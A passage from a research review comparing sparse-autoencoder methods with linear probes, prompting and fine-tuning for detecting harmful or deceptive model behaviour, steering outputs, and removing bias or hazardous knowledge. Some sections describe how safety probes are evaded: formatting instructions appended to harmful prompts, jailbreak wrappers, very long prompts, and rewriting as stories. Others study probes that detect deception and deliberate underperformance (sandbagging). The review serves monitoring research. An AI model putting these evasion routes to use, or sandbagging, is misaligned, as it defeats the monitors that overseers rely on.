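The experiment also had little chance of showing an advantage for SAE probes, though it could show them doing worse. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could have gained at most 0.001, which would be very hard to tell from noise. The predicted advantage depended on the linear probe learning spurious cues and then failing, but it barely failed. However, the ceiling can't explain why SAE probes scored below it, and they also did badly on Kantamneni and colleagues' shifted datasets, where the baselines left more room for improvement.

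### Bioweapons prompts in translation

Anthropic's earlier experiments on detecting bioweapons prompts were more favorable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. The SAE probes had a slight edge on synthetic prompts, but only with max-pooling. On a separate "human" dataset, a probe on Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may encourage overfitting, since it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt. In DeepMind's experiments, max-pooling was only slightly better than using one token near the end of the prompt. Smith and colleagues think this is because the model already gathers the evidence of harmful intent at that point.

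An SAE probe generalized better than a probe on raw activations, as DeepMind's team had hoped, when Bricken and colleagues changed the form of the test data. They translated one of the synthetic datasets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and put some of it into encodings such as base64. On this test set, the SAE probe scored 0.96 and the raw-activation probe scored 0.90. The SAE probe also classified a question about pneumonia as harmless in both normal and text-message spelling, while the other probe's classification changed with the spelling.

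This result may be weak evidence. The SAE was trained on data that was 90% biology, so it was much more specialised than Gemma Scope. The baseline could not learn which tokens to attend to, and in later tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, giving a baseline that ability removed most of the SAE's apparent advantage. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" was also active on instructions about academic formatting, which happened to occur mostly in harmless synthetic prompts. When Bricken and colleagues removed this latent and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on several of the synthetic datasets, including the translated one. Part of the 0.96 may therefore come from a cue unrelated to bioweapons.

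The same latent revealed a weakness in both classifiers. Bricken and colleagues took 300 harmful prompts and added three versions of such formatting instructions to each, making 900 attacks. Both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe rated almost all of them harmless. When the researchers inspected the raw-activation probe's largest weights for possible attacks, they found mainly polite thanks, which had much less effect. This is good evidence that latents can help people find a classifier's faults. It also supports DeepMind's fourth explanation, because the SAE had a readable latent for a spurious cue and the SAE probe relied on it.

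Bricken and colleagues also studied the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Where the latents did worse than raw activations, adding a prediction based on the residual closed the gap. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the latents. The researchers guess, but did not test, that shrinkage leaves a little of each latent's direction in the residual.

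### Deceptive answers

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour, but linear probes did better there too, according to Smith and colleagues. Linear probes for deception also have weaknesses, which *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examined using datasets from the Apollo work. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples of role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealed insider trading, but only 0.606 on answers in which the model deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging.

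They then tested whether a probe would transfer better if it could use only a few directions. They chose these from the principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, which take much less compute to find than an SAE takes to train. A language model read the training examples at both ends of each of the first 100 components, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. Nineteen components got the highest rating in two separate runs. Restricting the probe to these raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

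The idea behind the DeepMind experiment may have been partly right, since choosing a few directions by what they seem to mean did make a probe more robust, at least for one model and one training set. But those directions were principal components, and Yoo and Skapars did not include SAE latents in their main comparison, so we don't know whether latents would have been better candidates. Comparing the two on this task would be a fairer test of SAEs than detecting harmful intent, because the ordinary linear probe leaves plenty of room for improvement here.

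### Where linear probes fail

Linear probes for harmful requests don't always do as well as DeepMind's. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets. The probes caught at most 43% of harmful prompts from two datasets they had not seen, and in one case none. Simple classifiers based on word counts were nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that the probes had mostly learned typical phrasing and alarming words. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

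These results differ from 0.999 partly because the measures differ. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a probe can rank prompts well even when its threshold is badly wrong for new data. The training data probably matter too. DeepMind's team had evened out the formatting and included both jailbreaks and harmless tasks containing harmful text, so their probe could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on only 450 short prompts. Those probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in OR-Bench, one of the sources of DeepMind's out-of-distribution set.

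The probes that Tsatsos trained on four base models also worked unchanged on chat and reasoning models derived from them. Their AUROC on OR-Bench and ordinary instructions changed by −0.015 to +0.053. SAEs transfer less predictably. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, while an SAE for an early Gemma model reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. A developer who monitors with an SAE may therefore have to retrain it when the model changes.

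In the most realistic test, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble legitimate security questions (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 70% of attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks and 99% of those placed in very long prompts. In a long prompt, the harmful tokens are too few to change the average much. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.9994, compared with −1 without the attack.

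The remedy was a better way of combining tokens. The probe the team selected for further tests computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 2.4% of the jailbroken attacks and 3.0% of those in long prompts, but 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. None of the classifiers in the main comparison uses an SAE, though several of the researchers had worked on the SAE experiment a year earlier.

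Anthropic's published work on monitoring also favours probes on raw activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers against a fixed set of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model also needs only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

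### Learning from safe examples alone

SAEs might have a better chance when developers have no examples of the harm they want to detect. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, describe a detector that learns only what safe responses look like and flags anything unusual. It encodes the activation on the last token of a response with an SAE, and groups the safe training responses into 50 to 200 clusters with similar latents. It then keeps only the latents that are most often active on safe data. A new response gets the score

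s = Σᵢ | zᵢ − μᵢ |

where the sum runs over the kept latents and μᵢ is the average strength of latent i in the nearest cluster. Suppose there are three such latents and the cluster averages are (2, 0, 1). A response with strengths (1.5, 0, 1) scores 0.5, and one with (0, 3, 1) scores 5, so a threshold of 2 would flag only the latter.

On the five larger models they tested, this method had an average AUROC of 0.904, and a more elaborate version that adapts the SAE to each cluster had 0.909. Two standard outlier-detection methods scored 0.893 and 0.903 on raw activations, so the SAE added very little. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993. The practical difference is larger than these figures suggest. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, the linear probe caught at least 90% of unsafe responses on each model, while the SAE methods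 caught between 26% and 72%. However, because the probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples, this comparison doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind of harm, which is the situation Chen and colleagues have in mind.

A detector of unusual responses can also mistake unfamiliar harmless text for harmful text. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the simpler method's AUROC fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, on three of the six models. They corrected this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labelled samples of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Both SAE methods then reached 0.96 or more on every model, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the linear probe.

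This is the best result for SAEs in detecting harm since DeepMind's experiment, but on Llama 3 8B, 1% of the unsafe data is more than 600 examples, because a single cluster contained over 60,000 unsafe responses. Tsatsos says a linear probe needs a few hundred labeled examples, so a developer with that many could train one instead.

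## Can they steer a model's output as well as prompting or fine-tuning?

Steering with SAE latents has so far worked less well than prompting. In the broadest comparison, from early 2025, an instruction in the prompt scored more than five times as high as an SAE latent. Later papers argue that this test used the wrong latents. With better ones, SAEs score close to a common form of fine-tuning, but prompting still scores higher.

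SAEs may steer well even though SAE probes perform poorly, because a probe reads a latent through the encoder's weights, while steering uses the decoder direction, which the SAE learns separately. A latent that misses many examples of its concept could still reliably steer the model's output toward that concept.

### Adding and clamping

Besides clamping a latent to a strength α, which adds (α − zᵢ) dᵢ to the activation, researchers can simply add a fixed multiple of its decoder direction on every token:

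x′ = x + α dᵢ

Adding α to a latent and clamping it to α have different effects only on tokens where the latent is already active. With α = 10, a latent at strength 0 goes to 10 either way, but a latent at strength 3 goes to 13 with addition and 10 with clamping. Clamping may therefore stop the concept from building up as the model processes its own steered output.

If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the model repeats a word or writes gibberish. The output breaks down partly because later layers rescale the activation to a standard length before using it, so a large added vector shrinks the original part, which carries the grammar of the sentence and the user's question. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the added vector is at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original part keeps 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 89%, of its size if the added vector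 has length 0.5, and 24% if it has length 4. Interference adds to the damage, because dᵢ overlaps slightly with the directions of other concepts and a large α raises those too.

Steering can also harm performance on tasks unrelated to the edit. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified latents for refusing requests. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on general benchmarks, even on harmless questions.

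### The AxBench comparison

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs. Each concept therefore had a latent that was supposed to match it, which should have helped the SAEs.

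The competing methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, and the data cost about 0.8 cents per concept. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half for the final score. GPT-4o mini also acted as judge. It gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

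score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 1 and 1 is 1.2. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 have the same ordinary average, 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0. A fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does gibberish full of the concept.

The prompting baseline put an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction per concept. The direction is trained both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the positive examples when added to the activations.

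The detection test used labelled passages, including difficult negative examples in which a related word appeared in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
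| SAE, latent chosen on labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Even prompting scored less than half of the maximum on the smaller model, though it reached about 1.07 on the larger one. The SAE scored between 0.14 and 0.19 at every layer.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the SAE on the same concept, counting ties as half a win. Prompting won 94.5% of these comparisons, LoRA 82.5%, ReFT-r1 81.8% and difference in means 58.7%. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives slightly higher ones for ReFT-r1 and difference in means.) At the later layer of the 9B model, difference in means won only 52.2%. So SAEs were far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but only somewhat behind difference in means, the simplest alternative direction.

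### Good detectors that steer badly

Choosing the latent on labelled data rather than by its label raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so labels that pointed to the wrong latent caused much of the SAE's weakness at detection. (A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts were probably close to lists of words.) But the latents chosen on labelled data steered slightly worse. The mismatch was greater for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

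The two-dimensional example from the beginning shows how this can happen. To detect a concept whose direction was (1, 0), the encoder needed the weights (1, −0.75), where the −0.75 cancelled out another concept that overlapped with the first. Steering by adding (1, −0.75) would add the −0.75 to the activation too, which would also push it away from whatever the second axis represents.

An SAE has a separate decoder direction, so it shouldn't have this problem. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and a wrong label counts against the SAE even if the latent steers well. For the 2B model, they had to use SAEs trained on the base version because none were available for the chat version.

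Clamping, the method behind Anthropic's demonstrations, did worse than addition, averaging 0.088, though the difference was smaller on the larger model. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow the instruction less closely, which is consistent with what Anthropic had found when steering against social bias.

SAEs have the advantage that nobody needs to name a concept before training. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 need training data for each named concept, but at 0.8 cents per concept, the data for 16,000 concepts would cost about $130. Wu and colleagues used each method to train a collection of that many directions, one per concept, and released both as replacements for SAEs.

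### Repeating the Golden Gate demonstration

These scores are hard to reconcile with the Claude model that called itself the Golden Gate Bridge. An attempt to reproduce that demonstration with the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used a latent for the Eiffel Tower. The best steering strength was about half the typical length of the activation, but the usable range was narrow and depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model said it was a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and brought the tower into its answer at 11.

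The steered model scored 0.44 on 400 instructions at the best single strength, using AxBench's criteria but a different judge. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when a system prompt told it to mention the tower. The steered responses averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.00, but the steered model's score was less than half of that because many responses got a zero on at least one criterion. A single strength was too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

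In this experiment, clamping increased the concept score without harming the other scores, contrary to AxBench's findings. A penalty on repeated words also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower latents across four layers was barely better than steering one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, on three other tasks, adding more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering with any of the selection methods it tested.

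A hand-picked latent for a famous landmark is an easier test of steering than an average AxBench concept, but one sentence in the system prompt still worked much better than steering. Anthropic used a much larger model and hasn't disclosed every detail of its method, so this result doesn't show what steering can do at that scale.

### Latents that produce their concept

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench selected latents by the wrong property. A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on what the latent makes the model write. They measure these two properties separately.

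Both measures start from a list of 20 tokens. To get it, Arad and colleagues send the latent's decoder direction straight to the model's output layer, skipping the layers in between, and take the tokens that it favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the latent turned up, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

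(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the unedited model, which is close to zero. The first factor hardly matters. A token with a probability of at least 0.001 can't rank below 1,000th, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor is then above 0.99. In practice, the output score is the probability that the model's next token will be the top token on the list.

One latent in layer 8, which was active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues turned it up moderately on the prompt "She saw a", the text didn't mention anything primary. When they turned it up further, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22, whose listed tokens were forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the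 model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

The difference between these two layers is typical. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. Researchers commonly choose latents by the text that activates them, so they tend to pick ones that steer badly.

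Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text. This test is partly circular, because it uses the same list to compute the score and to measure success. The AxBench results are better evidence, since its judge doesn't use the list. The table gives steering scores on Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
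| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the filter, SAEs overtook difference in means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at one. The filter produced most of the improvement at layer 20, but other differences in the set-up produced about three quarters of it at layer 31, where the SAE's score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before any filtering.

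Each AxBench concept is the label of one latent, so filtering out a latent presumably removes its concept as well. The filtered SAE score would then be an average over only the concepts on which SAEs do best, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. A fair comparison would require the scores of LoRA and difference in means on the concepts that passed the filter.

The output score may not be the best filter either. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) reports that another selection rule improved steering by about 50% over the output score. It also found only a weak link between how interpretable SAEs are and how well they steer.

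### Starting from tags that people wrote

Jørgensen and Hansen replace AxBench's labels as well as its latents. As described earlier, they match latents with the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They used 11 of the site's forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. A latent predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and each pair of latent and tag gets the score

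F = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts on which the latent correctly predicts the tag, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The factor c depends on how common the tag is. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. They chose this weighting because users often leave out tags for things a post mentions only in passing, so many apparent false alarms are not real errors. The heavy penalty favours a high threshold, so a latent has to be active on much of a post to count as predicting the tag.

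They then removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping each latent and scored the responses as in AxBench. On several forums, the average score came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA but stayed below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the gap in the average score must have come largely from responses being less fluent and following the instruction less closely.

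The improvement doesn't seem to come from the steering procedure. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The improvement also doesn't come mainly from the output score, since leaving out that filter made only a modest difference. Latents that predicted a tag well also tended to produce it. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen and seems to contradict AxBench, where latents chosen for detection steered no better than the others.

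The likely explanation is that the two studies choose concepts differently. Wu and colleagues pick a concept first and then look for the best latent, even if no good one exists. Jørgensen and Hansen compare all combinations of latents and tags and keep the 50 best matches, so a forum with 1,000 tags would lose at least 950 of them before the test begins. This is a reasonable way to show that some latents do what their labels suggest, but someone who needs to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind and can't swap it for one that the SAE represents well.

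The comparison with LoRA has a similar weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen used the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported for the original AxBench concepts, instead of training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They did rerun prompting, and it scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler. LoRA would probably have improved too, and then the SAEs would no longer match it.

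All of these scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o mini judged the responses. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave some responses a concept score of 0 even though they matched the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher ratings than GPT-4o mini on some aspects of the responses, but there was no clear sign that its scores were biased towards one method.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and see its value in research, where it can confirm a feature's label. They also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because chat models are trained to follow prompts, but for practitioners that training is a reason to use prompts. A stronger argument for steering is that users can override a prompt with a jailbreak, which Wu and colleagues mention as a reason to study steering. AxBench doesn't test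 jailbreaks, since its instructions come from cooperative users.

### Reasoning steps, JSON and lower case

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered towards a way of answering rather than a topic. The baseline was the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without an instruction or worked examples. To choose a latent, Xie listed those most active on the last token of each kind of prompt and removed any on both lists.

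A constant push often made the model repeat one word, such as "Since". Xie therefore let the strength decline over the course of the answer:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 on the first token, 75 on the second and less than 1 on the ninth. The edit starts the model on a step-by-step solution and then has almost no direct effect on later tokens.

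Xie reports that, with this schedule, steering with a latent associated with reasoning beat difference in means on school mathematics problems. This is one of the few steering results in which an SAE beats a simple baseline. But Xie tested base versions of Gemma 2, since the chat version already reasons step by step without steering. Xie also observes that the effect resembles adding a guiding word to the prompt, which is much easier.

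The results on output formats are mixed, although Xie describes the two methods as matching on this benchmark. Difference in means made the model answer in JSON, a common data format, on 97.56% of the test prompts. Of three latents with labels related to JSON, the best succeeded on 43.9% and another on none. Adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt worked on 67.07%.

Steering with the two candidate latents produced lower-case answers 91% and 92% of the time, compared with 96% for difference in means. Both methods beat the written instruction, which the model followed 80% of the time, so steering can occasionally improve on a prompt. However, one latent's label seemed to be about audio and the other's about punctuation, so someone searching the labels for lower case wouldn't have found either. Xie advises treating Neuronpedia's labels as a supplementary reference.

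### The same latent in different contexts

Steering adds the same vector in every context, so it works best if a latent has the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether latents do this in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAE designs. They took up to 64 contexts in which a latent was active, removed it in each, and recorded the change in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. They then compared the directions of these changes using the average cosine between them, which is 1 if removing the latent always lowers the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions, and near 0 if it lowers "apple" in one context and "car" in another.

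One group of latents was involved in recalling which country a city is in. Another was active when the model had to use information in the prompt, for example by finding an earlier occurrence of a sequence of words and copying the word that followed it.

Consistent effects were very rare in both groups. In the first group, the number of latents with a single direction of effect was 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 or 6 of 1,750, depending on the SAE design. Between 14% and 36% had effects that stayed within a few directions. In the second group, only three of the 239 selected latents had a single direction of effect. Most of the others either had widely scattered effects or didn't fit any of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues defined.

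The latents in the second group still affected the model's performance. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, removing nine of these latents from one of the SAEs lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents that were about as active lowered it only to 93.6% on average. A latent can therefore be essential to a task without pushing the output in any fixed direction.

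This evidence bears on steering only indirectly, because Hoang and colleagues removed latents at their normal strength, whereas steering often turns them up far beyond it. Scattered effects are also not always a problem. A user who wants more French content would want a latent for France to favour different words in a recipe than in a history lesson. The finding matters more for operations such as copying, where the right output depends entirely on the prompt. A fixed vector is unlikely to control these well, and Hoang and colleagues suggest the edit would have to change with the context.

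## Can they remove bias or unwanted knowledge from a model?

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to remove gender from a classifier and artistic styles from an image generator, but they have not beaten fine-tuning at removing hazardous knowledge from a language model. Removal is a stricter test than steering towards a topic, because it requires suppressing a concept wherever the model uses it and leaving everything else unchanged. Steering a model to mention the Eiffel Tower more often can still be useful if it occasionally fails.

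### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known success is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a procedure from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) for repairing a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. Marks and colleagues built a worst case from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In their training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do equally well by learning gender or profession. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

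A linear classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M got 61.9% of the professions right on balanced test data. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, which shows that it had mostly learned gender.

The repair starts by finding the latents that the classifier depends on. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for several components of every layer, and they wanted to know how much the classifier's loss m would change if they set a given latent to zero. Running the model once per latent would take too long, so they estimated the change from the slope of the loss:

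change in m ≈ −zᵢ × (∂m/∂zᵢ)

Suppose a latent has strength 2 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, a slope of −0.3. Ablating the latent should then raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope can change as the strength falls to zero, so it was measured at ten points along the way.

This produced a list of 67 latents. A person then checked which texts activated each latent and which tokens became more or less likely without it, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 latents and retested the classifier. In an optional last step, they retrained it on the same one-sided data with the latents still ablated.

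The table gives percentages on the balanced test data. A gender score of 50 is ideal because the classifier's answers then carry no information about gender. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
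| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are measures of how closely the activation matches each concept vector in a list. It was the only competitor that, like SHIFT, used no balanced labels. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick the neurons, the result was much worse.

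They later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where the person judged 43 of 46 latents irrelevant. Ablation alone did more damage there, and profession accuracy reached only 76.0%, compared with 90.2% for the concept bottleneck. Retraining raised it to 95.0%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating 43 random latents changed almost nothing.

SHIFT needs a set of SAEs for the model and a person to judge dozens of latents, and two people may judge them differently. But unlike most methods for removing spurious correlations, it doesn't need labelled examples that break the correlation between gender and profession. The person also doesn't need to suspect a gender bias beforehand, because the gendered latents appear in the list they judge.

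### Deleting the gendered words instead

A much simpler method does about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that a linear probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% in the worst group after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were deleted from the one-sided training data. These scores are almost the same as those of SHIFT with retraining. The choice of layer mattered, since word deletion gave only 86.5% at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had trained their classifier. But with another model, the paper reports 92.7% from the embeddings alone, the vectors that represent each token before the model processes any context.

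SHIFT also seems to work largely at the level of words. Of the 55 latents, 10 came from the SAE on the embeddings. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when ablating only the other 45.

The post attributes this to a fault in the dataset, not in SHIFT. A commenter agreed that word deletion worked as well here, but noted that the experiment still ruled out one possible failure, in which ablation leaves enough information about gender for the retrained classifier to relearn it. The commenter still worried that SHIFT might amount to deleting gendered words, and so would fail wherever word deletion fails. The 45 other latents did help on their own, which suggests that SHIFT can do somewhat more than that, though the commenter considered this kind of evidence very weak. Word deletion also requires knowing which words to delete. To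 show a practical advantage, SHIFT would have to remove a cue that a word list can't capture. The post suggests using SHIFT to improve a deception probe.

### Turning bias latents up and down

A chat model is harder to correct than a classifier, because it has to keep its other abilities. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents from the 34-million-latent SAE. Most had labels about stereotypes, discrimination, political views or neutrality. The main test of bias was BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias, and a second set of questions covered opinions on abortion and immigration. The paper also used two knowledge tests, the general exam MMLU and the biomedical PubMedQA, to check whether the steered model was still usable.

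*Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) varied the steering strength from −20 to 20, where 0 means no steering. Between −5 and 5, the knowledge scores hardly changed for any of the 29 latents, but outside that range they dropped steeply. One example in the paper's appendix uses a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" and a sentence that begins with someone asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered endings with both "he" and "she". At 5, it used "she" and added that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching and didn't finish the sentence.

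Within the safe range, steering often changed the wrong bias scores or moved scores in the wrong direction. Moving the "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. As in the tests by Arad and colleagues, the text that activates a latent was a poor predictor of its effect. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%.

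Latents for neutrality and for multiple perspectives worked best, lowering bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent reduced the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without hurting accuracy on BBQ, though the overall score fell by only about 3%. With 29 latents and noisy scores (the researchers sampled only ten answers per question), a few improvements would appear by chance, but a consistent drop across all nine categories is less likely to be luck.

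Prompts had side effects too. When the researchers told the model that it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. The prompts were also very effective on abortion itself, where the model chose anti-abortion answers 83% of the time with the first prompt and 13% with the second. Anthropic considered the comparison between prompts and latents inconclusive, so the SAE has no demonstrated advantage over prompting, which takes almost no effort.

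Anthropic did not compare the latents with steering directions computed from labelled examples. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, tested such directions without SAEs. They used part of BBQ to compute one vector for each of eight kinds of bias. After tuning on BBQ, the vectors improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and 1% on StereoSet. The last two are benchmarks that weren't used for tuning. The vectors beat prompting on all three. We can't say whether they work better than SAE latents without testing both methods on the same model, but someone who already has a labelled benchmark for a bias can build these vectors without training an SAE.

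The results also depend on how the latents are chosen. Anthropic chose them by the text that activates them. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared two ways of choosing which latents to ablate in Gemma-2-9B, by their correlation with the bias and by their estimated effect on the model's output, as in SHIFT. Ablating latents chosen by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. For biases about education, choosing by correlation worked better. So developers can sometimes reduce a bias without removing the model's knowledge of who belongs to which group, but they can't count on one rule to find the right latents.

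### Hazardous biology

Removing knowledge after training is called unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried it on two small Gemma chat models, using a public set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. Because guessing gets a quarter of such questions right, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, about one in seven. They measured side effects by testing the models on unrelated exam questions and on predicting ordinary web text.

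The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their usual values and keeps its activations on Wikipedia text the same.

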